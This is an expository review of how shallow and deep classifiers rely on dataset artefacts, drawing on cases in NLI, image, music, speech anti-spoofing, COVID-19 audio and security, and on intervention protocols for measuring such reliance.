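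Several methods for making deep networks more robust are built on the assumption that weak models mostly learn artefacts. The method of Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, has three steps:

1. Train a small network on the data in the usual way, then freeze it.
2. Train a large network together with the small one. Add their raw scores for each class, compute the error from the sum, and update only the large network.
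3. Discard the small network and use the large one alone.

The second step makes the large network concentrate on what the small one gets wrong. With two classes, let a and m be the small and large networks' raw scores for the correct class. The push that the large network receives to raise m is

1 − 1/(1 + e^−(m + a))

Suppose the large network gives both classes equal probability (m = 0). If the small network is confident and right (a = 4), the push is only 0.02. The push rises to 0.50 if the small network also gives both classes equal probability (a = 0), and to 0.98 if it is confident and wrong (a = −4). Examples that can be solved from the artefact alone therefore hardly affect the large network.

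Sanh and colleagues trained a small network, TinyBERT (4 million parameters), and a large one, BERT (110 million), on the same MultiNLI data. They tested both on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words. In MultiNLI, pairs with this much overlap are usually entailments, but half of the pairs in HANS are not.

| Network | MultiNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, no entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
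| TinyBERT | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT, trained with TinyBERT | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |

The comparison between TinyBERT and BERT is some of the best evidence that weaker models depend more on artefacts, because the two networks had the same training data. TinyBERT scored 0.4%, far below random guessing, because it labelled nearly every pair with overlapping words as entailment. BERT did this less often, though still most of the time. However, TinyBERT is a small pretrained network with two layers, not a classical classifier on hand-designed features.

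In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) call their weak model "shallow", but it is BERT trained on only 2,000 MultiNLI examples. They chose it after an experiment in which they added an artificial code for the label to some training sentences. Early in training, BERT classified nearly all test sentences correctly when the code was correct, and nearly all incorrectly when it was false. A deep network can thus behave like a weak model just because it has seen little data.

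Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, train the weak and strong models at the same time. The training loss is the error of the combined prediction plus 0.2 times the error of the weak model alone. Training therefore favours leaving simple patterns to the weak model. A further constraint discourages the two models from using the same information. The weak model differed from task to task. In the results below, each test set contains examples on which a known artefact or other misleading cue gives the wrong answer.

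| Work | Weak model | Test | Ordinary training | With weak model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Network without convolution | Digits on coloured backgrounds | 67.8% | 81.2% |
| Clark and colleagues | Classifier on the strong model's middle layers | Questions about images | 57.7% | 66.1% |
| Clark and colleagues | Bag-of-words network | HANS | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| Clark and colleagues | Classifier on the strong model's early layers | Animals on misleading backgrounds | 78.4% | 80.0% |
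| Utama and colleagues | BERT trained on 2,000 examples | HANS | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| Sanh and colleagues | TinyBERT | HANS | 62.4% | 68.8% |

All of these gains came with some loss of accuracy on ordinary test data. Sanh and colleagues' gain on HANS also looks smaller here than in the previous table because their network got worse on the half of HANS where entailment was the correct answer.

### Weak models also learn the task

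The methods work only if the weak model learns little beyond the artefact. Clark and colleagues also tried training the weak model first and freezing it, as Sanh and colleagues do. The strong model always performed poorly, sometimes close to chance. They think their weak models had learned far more than the artefact, so the strong model learned to avoid valid approaches to the task. The weak model for animal photographs, for instance, reached about 81% accuracy when trained alone.

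Sanh and colleagues saw the same problem when they replaced TinyBERT with a network of 41 million parameters. The large network trained with it learned to predict labels that contradicted the smaller network's. It scored 97% on the HANS pairs without entailment but 3% on those with it, and only 28% on MultiNLI, which is worse than guessing. Limited capacity does not necessarily restrict a classifier to artefacts, and a good shallow classifier may learn a great deal about the task.

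The method also depends on the artefact being common. *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) points out that in the usual benchmarks most training examples carry the artefact, and a weak model learns these examples first partly because there are so many. If the artefact is rare, the weak model mostly learns from examples without it. It then predicts those examples accurately, so the method wrongly trains the strong model to ignore them.

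*Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (2021) tested whether a strong model treats supposedly biased examples as a weak one does. In about a third to a half of the examples in MultiNLI and a fact-checking dataset, the strong model handled the input differently from models that had limited capacity or were given only part of the input. This is a problem for debiasing methods, which assume that the strong model would take the same shortcut. It also fits the view that weak models depend more on artefacts, at least if the strong model was using something better than the shortcut in those cases.

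A debiased network may also keep information about an artefact it has stopped using, so better results on a test like HANS do not show that the information is gone. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) tested many combinations of weak model and training method and found that the bias became more accessible.

### The copyright mark on horse photographs

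The best-known case of a shallow classifier using an artefact that a deep network ignored comes from Lapuschkin and colleagues. They compared a shallow classifier and a deep network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had already compared the two types on the same benchmark.

The shallow classifier combines a Gaussian mixture model with a linear support vector machine. It first describes small patches of the image with hand-designed features that record edge directions, and compresses each description to 80 numbers. A mixture of 256 Gaussians represents the patches of the whole training set. A long list of numbers, called a Fisher vector, then summarises how the patches of one image differ from this mixture, much as an i-vector does for a recording. The classifier computes one Fisher vector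 for the whole image and one for each of seven smaller areas, joins the eight vectors and passes them to the support vector machine.

The deep classifier was a convolutional network. Both classifiers were good at finding horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right images above the others, was 80.45% for the Fisher-vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. Nothing in these scores showed that the two worked differently.

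Lapuschkin and colleagues then used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a classifier's score among the image's pixels. The most important pixels for the network were on the horse and its rider, while those for the Fisher-vector classifier were often in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright mark. Researchers had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the mark.

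Such heatmaps only suggest what a classifier uses, so the experimenters also edited some images. When they removed the mark from a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the mark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier labelled it a horse. These test-time interventions are good evidence that this classifier relied on the mark and the network did not.

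The Fisher-vector classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water below them. It predicted "aeroplane" for a shipwreck on land, while the network still used the wreck's outline as evidence of a boat. Water is not strictly an artefact, but the example suggests that the classifier relied on context beyond a single mark.

However, the two classifiers had different training data. The Fisher-vector classifier learned only from the 2007 photographs. The network had already trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection that includes zebras and sorrel horses, and then trained on photographs from the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. The network also received ten versions of each photograph, cropped in different places and mirrored. Cropping can remove a mark at the edge, and mirroring moves it from the left corner to the right.

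Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the small size and limited variety of the 2007 data and to what the network had learned from ImageNet. They also mention the division of the image into areas, each with its own set of numbers in the Fisher vector. A mark that always appears in the same corner therefore has features that encode little else. This effect comes from the front end and does not depend on the number of layers in the classifier.

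The network also relied on an artefact of its own. It needed square images, so the experimenters padded the others by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network learned to use. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The Fisher-vector classifier accepted images of any shape, so it needed no padding.

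## The case that data and features matter more than the classifier

A classifier can use an artefact only if the artefact correlates with the label in the training data and the front end preserves it. On the third view, these two conditions largely determine whether a classifier relies on the artefact, and the classifier's depth matters much less. Chettri and colleagues similarly argue that artefacts can affect any model.

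Suppose that some recordings in each class carry a mark that is unrelated to everything else about them. When a recording has the mark, the best possible classifier for such data adds this term to its score:

log P(mark | genuine) − log P(mark | spoofed)

If 10% of genuine and 90% of spoofed recordings have the mark, the term is log(0.1/0.9) = −2.2, which moves the score towards "spoofed". If half of each class has it, the term is zero and the mark is useless. If every spoofed recording has it and no genuine one does, the term is minus infinity and outweighs all other evidence. A classifier that relies on the mark in this last case has learned its training data correctly.

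This formula is the same for every type of classifier. But it describes an ideal classifier, and real ones may depart from it in different ways.

### Watermarks on synthetic speech

Some speech generators now add an inaudible watermark that identifies their output as synthetic. If the human recordings in a training set have no watermark, the watermark becomes an artefact. In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) tested what a detector learns from such data by changing only its training set.

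The experimenters trained two versions of the network AASIST, one on the original ASVspoof 2019 recordings and one on the same recordings with a watermark called PerTh added to every spoofed one. They trimmed the silence at both ends of each recording because its length differs between genuine and spoofed recordings. This made the task harder, so the error rates are higher than those usually published for AASIST. The table gives the average EER over three training runs.

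| Test recordings with the watermark | Trained without watermarks | Trained with watermarked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| Neither class | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Genuine only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| Both classes | 12.9% | 17.4% |

The detector trained with watermarks looks almost perfect in the first row, which is an intensified configuration, but mostly ranks the classes the wrong way round in the third, which is an inverted one. The detector trained without watermarks also varies a little, so watermarks slightly disturb detection even when they were absent from training, but this effect is far too small to explain the second column.

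The EER of 17.4% in the last row understates the errors made when the threshold is fixed in advance. With a fixed threshold, the detector trained with watermarks labelled 58% of watermarked genuine recordings as fake, whether or not the fakes also had watermarks, compared with 0.3% for the other detector. It also missed 80% of fakes without watermarks, compared with 37% for the other detector.

Müller and Debus then repaired the detector by changing the data again. They trained it on the original recordings plus a watermarked copy of each one, so half of each class had the watermark and the term in the formula above was zero. The EER on test data without watermarks fell from 31.2% to 14.4%, close to the 13.8% of the detector trained without watermarks. On In-the-Wild, a separate collection of real and fake speech, the EER fell from 27.4% to 17.4%. Adding the watermark to genuine speech now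 changed the share of false alarms by less than one percentage point.

Two other networks, Nes2Net and TCM-ADD, behaved the same way. After training with watermarked fakes, they had EERs of 0.3% and 0.5% when the test fakes had the watermark, and 80.3% and 67.0% when the genuine speech had it instead.

Other artefacts can have equally large effects. In *Beyond Silence*, Shim, Sahidullah and colleagues (2024) trained AASIST-L, a smaller version of AASIST, on data in which they had altered one class at a time, then tested it on unaltered recordings. Its EER rose from 1.59% with unaltered training data to 71.02% when they added noise to the genuine training recordings. Compressing the genuine recordings as MP3 files raised the EER to 16.21%, while compressing the spoofed ones raised it only to 3.68%. The network was the same each time, so the differences came from the type of artefact and the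 class that carried it.

These experiments are strong evidence that training data can both create and remove reliance on an artefact. They cannot show that a shallow classifier would respond the same way, because every detector tested is a deep network. The watermark might not affect a GMM if its cepstral features discard it, which would also fit the view that data and features matter more than the classifier.

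### Music classifiers and inaudible sound

Research on music offers clear examples of shallow classifiers that rely on artefacts. Bob Sturm calls a music classifier a "horse", after the horse Clever Hans, if it seems to recognise something like genre but works from irrelevant characteristics. *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (Sturm, 2014) describes two experiments, modelled on the tests of Hans, to explain why three leading systems scored so well. When Sturm proposed that other researchers discuss such systems, in *On horses in MIR* (2014), Thibault Langlois replied that "the problem is mostly with the datasets". Langlois thought that anyone who trained a genre classifier on one popular collection would find it very hard not to produce a horse.

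*Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems* (Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar, 2016) examined support vector machines whose results were among the best reported on GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 half-minute excerpts in ten genres. The classifiers used features from the scattering transform, which passes the sound through a bank of fixed filters, each tuned to a band of frequencies, and records how much energy comes through. A second layer of fixed filters can describe how that energy rises and falls. The simplest version has one layer and produces 85 numbers for each stretch of sound. Twelve of them come from bands centred below 20 Hz, too low for people to hear.

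The experimenters filtered the test recordings to weaken everything below 20 Hz by at least 30 decibels, a thousandfold drop in energy. They could not hear any difference, but the SVM's accuracy on the 85 numbers fell from 79.2% to 31.6%, where guessing would give 10%. With the second layer of filters, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 50.8%.

They also replaced the SVM with a decision tree, which sorts examples by checking one feature at a time. Using only the 12 inaudible features, the tree chose the right genre 60.4% of the time. After they removed repeated and distorted recordings and made sure no artist appeared in both the training and test sets, the same kind of tree was right 22.5% of the time. The inaudible sound therefore probably identified artists or recordings more than genres.

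Under this stricter division of the data, accuracy also fell for classifiers that used all 85 numbers, from 79.2% to 55.0% for the SVM and from 71.6% to 42.4% for the tree. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues concluded that the features probably caused the difference, whichever learning algorithm used them. Deep networks had the same problem with this dataset. *Are deep neural networks really learning relevant features?* (2014) reports that taking account of repeated recordings and artists "dramatically changes the results" for networks trained on GTZAN.

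Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon (2019) repeated the filtering test on a much larger scale in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*. They combined 12 sets of features with eight learning algorithms and trained every combination on each of 40 samples of GTZAN, which gave 3,840 classifiers. Removing the inaudible sound from the test recordings reduced average recall (the share of each genre that a classifier finds) by 41% to 57% of its former value for the four sets of scattering features, and by no more than 4% for the other eight sets. One of these eight consisted of cepstral coefficients, whose filters are all centred above 20 Hz.

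An artefact explains the fall in recall after filtering better than the loss of deep bass that legitimately identifies some genres does. Losing that bass should have hurt hip-hop badly, but its recall fell by only 5.5%, compared with 37.2% for jazz.

A deep network's features can make it immune to one artefact and sensitive to another. In *¿El Caballo Viejo?*, Sturm, Kereliuk and Larsen describe networks trained on the rhythms of ballroom dance music, whose performance changed greatly when the experimenters slightly sped up or slowed down the recordings. Sturm (2016) reports in *The "Horse" Inside* that the features in this kind of system cover only 110 to 4,430 Hz. These features would exclude GTZAN's inaudible sound, but they preserve tempo. Tempo is a legitimate cue for naming a dance, though not for recognising a rhythmic pattern that dancers could perform at several speeds.

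### Detecting COVID-19 from the voice

The music experiments compare mostly shallow classifiers with one another. A British study, *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022), applied the same correction to one shallow classifier and two deep ones. It collected recordings from 67,842 people with known test results, of whom 23,514 had COVID-19.

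Most people who joined through the national testing programme had taken a test because they had symptoms, which strengthened the link between symptoms and infection among the participants. Coppock and colleagues illustrate this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random infected person above a random uninfected one (0.5 is chance). A rule based only on whether someone has symptoms would have an AUC of 0.85 among the participants but 0.73 in a general population with typical rates of symptoms. A classifier that could detect the sound of a blocked nose or a sore throat would therefore look better in the study than in ordinary use.

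To remove this advantage, the researchers built a matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. Every combination of age group, gender, recruitment channel and six facts about symptoms and respiratory health was equally common in both groups. They gave it to three classifiers:

- a linear SVM on 6,373 hand-designed features
- a transformer, a deep network that had already trained on more than two million unlabelled audio clips
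- a Bayesian neural network, which estimates its own uncertainty, built on the image network ResNet-50

The table shows each classifier's AUC on the standard test set and on the matched one, after the same training. The percentage in brackets is the share of the classifier's advantage over chance that it lost on the matched set. For the SVM on spoken sentences, this is (0.732 − 0.596) / (0.732 − 0.5) = 59%.

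| Recording | SVM | Transformer | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentence | 0.732 to 0.596 (59%) | 0.800 to 0.619 (60%) | 0.776 to 0.623 (55%) |
| Three coughs | 0.727 to 0.568 (70%) | 0.750 to 0.577 (69%) | 0.751 to 0.578 (69%) |
| One cough | 0.712 to 0.544 (79%) | 0.742 to 0.561 (75%) | 0.732 to 0.570 (70%) |
| Exhalation | 0.646 to 0.555 (62%) | 0.701 to 0.581 (60%) | 0.683 to 0.569 (62%) |

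The deep networks were more accurate on the standard test, and their accuracy usually fell by more in absolute terms. But for each type of recording, the three classifiers lost very similar shares of their advantage over chance. The type of recording made more difference than the classifier did. This is some of the best support for the third view, because the classifiers differ so much in design and size.

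The losses reflect more than reliance on an artefact. COVID-19 causes coughs, so matching removes some legitimate information along with the part that recruitment added. The standard test set also differs from the matched one in other ways, such as its mix of ages. The classifiers may also have used different cues despite their similar losses.

Training on matched participants hardly helped. On spoken sentences, the AUC on the matched test set rose from 0.596 to 0.600 for the SVM, from 0.619 to 0.635 for the transformer and from 0.623 to 0.634 for the Bayesian network. The matched training set had only a fifth as many people, which may have limited the improvement. But the recordings may also have contained little evidence of infection beyond the symptoms, in which case no classifier could have done well.

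### Malware, code and network attacks

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, found artefacts in several security datasets. In one experiment, they trained linear SVMs on two datasets to detect malicious Android apps. Both datasets contained the same 10,000 harmless apps from the Google Play store. The first added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, a combination researchers may create by accident when they sample from public collections. The second took its malicious apps from Google Play.

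In an experiment by Arp and colleagues, a linear SVM using one set of features found 96.4% of malicious apps in the first dataset and 84.6% in the second. With another set, it found 88.3% and 73.4%. The address play.google.com was among the five features that most strongly indicated a harmless app, so the SVM using the first set had partly learned to recognise apps from Google Play. Malware on Google Play may also be harder to detect for other reasons. The experiment included no deep network, so it shows only that a linear SVM can use such an artefact.

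Their experiment on identifying programmers from their code does allow a comparison. The data came from a contest in which 204 people solved the same eight problems. Many contestants pasted a personal template into every solution, including code the solution never used. One of the two methods tested, by Caliskan and colleagues, gives hand-designed features of coding style to a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The other, by Abuhamad and colleagues, first learns its features with a recurrent neural network.

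When Arp and colleagues deleted the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of both methods fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below its original level. Both methods could have identified most programmers from the code that was used, but they relied heavily on the templates when these were available, whether their features were learned or hand-designed.

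In two other cases, a simple method outperformed a deep one on a dataset with artefacts. One dataset recorded an attack on a small network of household devices, in which harmless traffic seemed to stop as soon as the attack began. A rule that only counted packets in each ten-second window detected 99.6% of the malicious traffic at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Kitsune, a detector made of many small neural networks, detected 88.2%. The other dataset contained code snippets, some with security flaws. At a false alarm rate of 2.9%, an SVM that used only short runs of symbols detected 96.3% of the flaws, while a recurrent network with 18 times as many parameters detected 81.8%.

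Arp and colleagues suspect that this recurrent network was also only combining telltale symbols. They had noticed that certain buffer sizes, the amounts of memory a program sets aside, occurred almost entirely in safe code. But preprocessing replaced numbers with generic names, so the network never received the exact sizes. Nobody removed an artefact in either case, and a high score alone does not show which cues a classifier used.

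### Equal exposure and unequal use

The best objection to the third view is that two classifiers can have the same artefact available and use it to very different degrees. The 2019 music experiments provide evidence for this. All eight learning algorithms received the same feature sets and training samples. When the inaudible sound was gone, the SVMs lost 42.6% of their average recall, while naive Bayes lost 10.5%. Five other algorithms lost between 16.7% and 31.7%. These averages include the eight feature sets that barely preserved the artefact, so the losses on scattering features alone must have been larger.

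The eighth algorithm, a small neural network, performed close to chance from the start and had little accuracy to lose, so the experiment cannot compare shallow classifiers with deep ones. It does show large differences among shallow classifiers. Naive Bayes, like a GMM, compares how probable the features are under each class, so a result for SVMs may not apply to GMMs. The algorithms ran with their default settings, and tuning might have changed their ranking.

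*The GTZAN dataset* (2013) rejects the claim that the dataset's faults affect all genre classifiers equally. Hermann and colleagues gave linear and nonlinear networks the same data, and the nonlinear ones relied more on the artefact.

Müller and Debus found a less extreme form of the watermark shortcut in a commercial detector. Its maker confirmed that the training data included a lot of synthetic speech with the PerTh watermark. Adding this watermark to 100 genuine English recordings raised the number labelled as fake from 4 to 13. A watermark called WavMark, which the detector had probably not met in training, produced no false alarms. But the commercial detector caught nearly all fakes without a watermark, whereas the AASIST trained on watermarked fakes missed most of them. Müller and Debus attribute this to the commercial detector's much larger training set, from which it also learned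 real signs of synthesis. If they are right, the commercial detector relied less on the artefact because of its training data, which supports the third view more than the objection.

The objection shows that the choice of classifier matters, but the two conditions for reliance still hold. Classifiers on features without inaudible sound lost almost nothing when that sound was removed, and AASIST stopped relying on the watermark once both classes had it. The choice of classifier probably matters least when an artefact predicts the label perfectly and is easy to extract, as the watermark was. Classifiers can differ more when an artefact is less reliable and competes with other useful cues. Measuring how much they differ requires testing them on the same data and features.

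## How to compare classifiers under one intervention protocol

An experimenter has to make the same change to the data for two classifiers to find out which relies more on an artefact. How to interpret the result depends on whether the experimenter changes the test data, the training data or both.

### Changing the test data or the training data

A test-time intervention needs only a trained classifier, so it works even on a commercial detector whose training data are secret. But the score can change either because the classifier relied on the altered feature or because the altered recording no longer resembles anything in the training data.

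A second classifier, trained without the artefact, helps to show whether predictions change because the first classifier relies on the artefact or because the edit disturbs the image. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) added a small patch to 9,000 test images. The patch changed 33.5% of predictions from networks that had learned to depend on it, but only 1.2% from matching networks trained on clean images. The second figure estimates how often the patch changes predictions when a network has not learned to depend on it.

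A training-time intervention tests the learning procedure, so it cannot show whether a detector trained on the original data relies on an artefact. For example, a network might quickly learn to use planted noise even though the original classes were equally noisy. Retraining also adds chance variation to the results.

The two interventions work best together. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers trained some classifiers on clean recordings and others on recordings that paired the target sound with an unrelated one, such as applause with laughter. They then tested the classifiers with and without the unrelated sound. The unrelated sound helped the classifiers trained with it for four pairs, including applause with laughter and birds with wind, but showed no sign of helping for dogs with clocks. Planting an artefact therefore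 does not guarantee that a classifier will use it.

### Ten configurations of one dataset

A spoofing dataset has four subsets, because the training and test data each contain spoofed and genuine recordings. An experimenter can alter any combination of these subsets, which gives 16 possible configurations. In 2023, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues used five of these configurations in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, and Sahidullah and colleagues later used ten.

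The table shows the EER we would expect from two imaginary classifiers. One ignores the artefact and has an EER of 8% on the original data. The other uses only the artefact.

| Configuration | Artefact in training | Artefact in test | Ignores the artefact | Uses only the artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Neither class | Neither class | 8% | 50% |
| Fully intervened | Both classes | Both classes | 8% | 50% |
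| Mismatched (two versions) | Both classes, or neither | The opposite | 8% | 50% |
| Intensified (two versions) | One class | The same class | 8% | 0% |
| Inverted (two versions) | One class | The other class | 8% | 100% |

A real classifier usually falls between these extremes. The more it relies on the artefact, the wider the gap between its intensified and inverted EERs.

The remaining two configurations use the original training data and alter only one class in the test data, so they can reveal artefacts already in the dataset. For example, if genuine training recordings have longer silences than spoofed ones, adding silence to the spoofed test recordings should increase the errors of a detector that relies on this difference, and adding it to the genuine ones should reduce them.

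The constant 8% depends on the intervention leaving the real evidence of spoofing intact, but noise can mask faint traces of synthesis. The fully intervened and mismatched configurations give an idea of the size of this effect, because they treat both classes alike and the noise carries no information about the label.

Sahidullah and colleagues define an intervention by three parameters:

- its type, a function f(x; z) that turns a recording x into an altered one
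- the distribution of its strength z
- the probability ρ that a recording receives the change, set separately for each of the four subsets

For each recording, Shim and colleagues drew a random signal-to-noise ratio between 0 and 30 decibels for white noise, or a random bit rate between 16 and 256 kilobits per second for MP3 compression. The distribution of these values should be the same in every subset that receives the change. If genuine recordings got louder noise than spoofed ones, even the fully intervened configuration would contain an artefact.

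In the table, ρ is always 0 or 1. With ρ = 0.25, the experimenter would alter 500 of 2,000 recordings, chosen at random. Sahidullah and colleagues tried intermediate values in the test data, which is more realistic because a natural artefact often affects only part of a class. They used only 0 and 1 in the training data, where each new value requires retraining the classifier.

For each classifier, everything else stays fixed across configurations, including the number of recordings, the labels, the architecture, the loss function, the optimiser, the length of training, the batch size, the rule for choosing the final model and the augmentation. Sahidullah and colleagues also had one person run all the experiments on a given classifier, in the same computing environment.

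### Regressing the scores

The EER reduces thousands of scores to one number. To see how an intervention affects the scores themselves, Sahidullah and colleagues fit a linear regression:

s = μ + d·y + β_bon·Δ_bon + β_spf·Δ_spf + ε

Here s is a test recording's score, and y is 1 if the recording is genuine and 0 if it is spoofed. Without any intervention, μ is the average score of spoofed recordings and d is the distance between the two class averages. ε is the variation the other terms do not explain.

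Δ_bon is 0 if the test recording and the genuine ("bona fide") training recordings both have the artefact or both lack it, and 1 if only one of them has it. Δ_spf is defined the same way for the spoofed training recordings. If a classifier relies on the artefact, its score should fall when the test recording differs from the genuine training data and rise when it differs from the spoofed training data, so β_bon should be negative and β_spf positive.

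Suppose the genuine training recordings have the artefact and the spoofed ones do not. The regression then gives these average scores:

| Configuration | Test recording | Δ_bon | Δ_spf | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensified | Genuine, with artefact | 0 | 1 | μ + d + β_spf |
| Intensified | Spoofed, without artefact | 1 | 0 | μ + β_bon |
| Inverted | Genuine, without artefact | 1 | 0 | μ + d + β_bon |
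| Inverted | Spoofed, with artefact | 0 | 1 | μ + β_spf |

Subtracting the spoofed average from the genuine one gives the class separation:

intensified: d + (β_spf − β_bon)

inverted: d − (β_spf − β_bon)

The result is the same if the spoofed training recordings have the artefact instead. Sahidullah and colleagues treat the two coefficients as equal and opposite, with β_spf = β and β_bon = −β, which makes the separations d + 2β and d − 2β. When β exceeds d/2, the inverted separation is negative, so spoofed recordings score higher on average than genuine ones.

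If each class's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a separation of D gives

EER = Φ(−D/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For d = 2, the EERs are:

| β | Original | Intensified | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 15.9% | 0.6% | 69.1% |

The regression can also show which class's scores moved. For example, the intensified configuration might have μ = 0, d = 2 and a threshold fixed at 1. If β_spf = 1 and β_bon = 0, the genuine average rises from 2 to 3 and the spoofed average stays at 0. If β_spf = 0 and β_bon = −1, the genuine average stays at 2 and the spoofed average falls to −1. In both cases, the separation is 3 and the EER is 6.7%. But the detector wrongly accepts 15.9% of spoofed recordings in the first case and only 2.3% in the second, and the false rejection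 rates are reversed.

Sahidullah and colleagues lose much of this information by rescaling the scores separately in each configuration to the same overall mean and spread, which removes any shift that affects the whole test set. Treating the two coefficients as equal and opposite also assumes that both classes are equally affected. To find out which class's scores shifted, an experimenter should rescale all the scores using a single mean and spread, taken from unaltered data, and estimate the two coefficients separately.

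The regression also can't describe an intervention that simply makes the task harder. In a mismatched configuration, Δ_bon and Δ_spf are both 1 for every test recording, so both class averages shift by β_bon + β_spf and the separation stays d. But noise and compression often raised the EER in these configurations. Sahidullah and colleagues fit the regression only to the original, intensified and inverted configurations.

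### When a cue counts as a shortcut

Rubio and colleagues use a causal graph to define what counts as a shortcut. Its main parts are:

- M, the mechanism that produces the speech, which is either a human vocal tract or a speech generator
- Z, the traces that this mechanism inevitably leaves in the sound, such as a generator's errors in phase
- C_d, incidental effects of the way a dataset's makers produced it, such as the length of silences or the peak volume
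- C_i, outside influences such as telephone lines and compression, which do not depend on M

M influences Z and C_d, and Z, C_d and C_i influence the recording. M also determines whether the speech is genuine, so the label and C_d can be correlated even though neither causes the other. Dataset artefacts belong to C_d.

The detector turns the recording into an internal representation, and the representation into a score. Ideally, the representation depends on the recording only through Z. The detector has a shortcut if two conditions hold:

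1. C_d is correlated with the label in the training data.
2. The representation still depends on C_d when Z is held constant.

Under the second condition, two recordings with identical traces of synthesis can have different representations just because one begins with a longer silence.

We can check the first condition without a detector. Rubio and colleagues measure eleven acoustic properties of each recording and calculate how much their distributions differ between the classes. Sahidullah and colleagues build a simple classifier from a single property. When that property was the share of non-speech in the ASVspoof 2019 recordings, the classifier's EER was about 20%, far better than chance.

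The second condition is awkward to apply to shallow classifiers. A GMM on cepstral coefficients has no learned representation, and if its features preserve silence, they do so before any training. Even a network can encode a cue without using it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) added a microscope lens to images of skin and found that a network's early layers encoded the lens whether the network had learned to use it to predict melanoma or had trained on images without it. A better test for comparing classifiers is therefore whether the score depends on C_d when Z is held constant.

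Testing this would require changing C_d without changing Z, but an experimenter can alter only the recording as a whole. Rubio and colleagues argue that later edits can hide the traces left during synthesis but cannot change them. One of their interventions removes all sound below 2 kHz, which includes much of the speech. Even a detector that uses no shortcuts might then fail, because the real evidence may be missing. They consider silence a cleaner target because the gaps in speech contain few traces of synthesis.

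Adding silence can still push speech out of a detector's fixed input length. Rubio and colleagues add four seconds of silence or noise to the start or end of recordings, but their detector takes in only about 4.04 seconds. If it crops a recording after silence is added to the start, less than 0.04 seconds of the original remain. Four seconds is also far longer than the silences in the training data, so the detector might react to the unfamiliar input even if it never used silence as a cue. A shorter silence would be safer, provided the detector still receives all the speech.

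### Discovering and testing cues in text

In speech research, researchers usually choose which artefacts to test. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this choice for text classifiers and then tests whether a classifier depends on each cue. The paper applies the method to MultiNLI sentence pairs.

A language model first reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might act as cues. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false, such as a check for "no", "not" or "never" in the hypothesis. The model produced 625 candidates, and removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172.

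The next step uses Fisher's exact test to check whether each pattern is correlated with a label. The test gives the probability that an association at least as strong as the one observed would arise by chance, and the result is corrected for the large number of tests. A pattern must pass on one part of the data and again on another. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten highest-scoring patterns. The odds of contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contained a negation as when it did not.

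After examining the data, the method screens a trained classifier by selecting examples that contain a cue but have a different label from the one the cue suggests. If the classifier predicts the suggested label unusually often, the cue passes. All ten cues passed for both networks tested, BERT and the related RoBERTa. But sentences with negation may also differ from other sentences in ways that affect the predictions.

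The last step therefore edits the text. One language model rewrites an example to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the label. If either check fails, the first model tries again. The classifier then predicts labels for both versions of each example, and Ravuru and Srivastava calculate the average change

Δp = p(suggested label, edited text) − p(suggested label, original text)

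A classifier counts as using a cue if Δp is negative, large enough and statistically significant in a paired test. BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, with the same result for all three random seeds. Word overlap between the two sentences had the largest effect. Removing it reduced the predicted probability of entailment by an average of 15 percentage points.

Neither network appeared to use the cue with the highest odds ratio (10.01), which pairs a word such as "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model relies on the cue. But the test had only 27 pairs of texts and about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, so the result is too uncertain to show that the networks ignored the cue.

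RoBERTa appeared unaffected by three cues that BERT used. This comparison is more informative because both networks were tested on the same edited texts. A shallow classifier could be tested on them too. An edit may change more than its target, though. Ravuru and Srivastava often removed several cues together, so Δp can overstate the effect of any one of them. In a check of 100 accepted edits, the correct label was unchanged in 94.

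They also tried the method on film reviews, where words such as "excellent" correlate with the label because they express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. None of the 13 word patterns tested had a significant effect when removed, presumably because the classifiers could recognise the opinion from the rest of the review.

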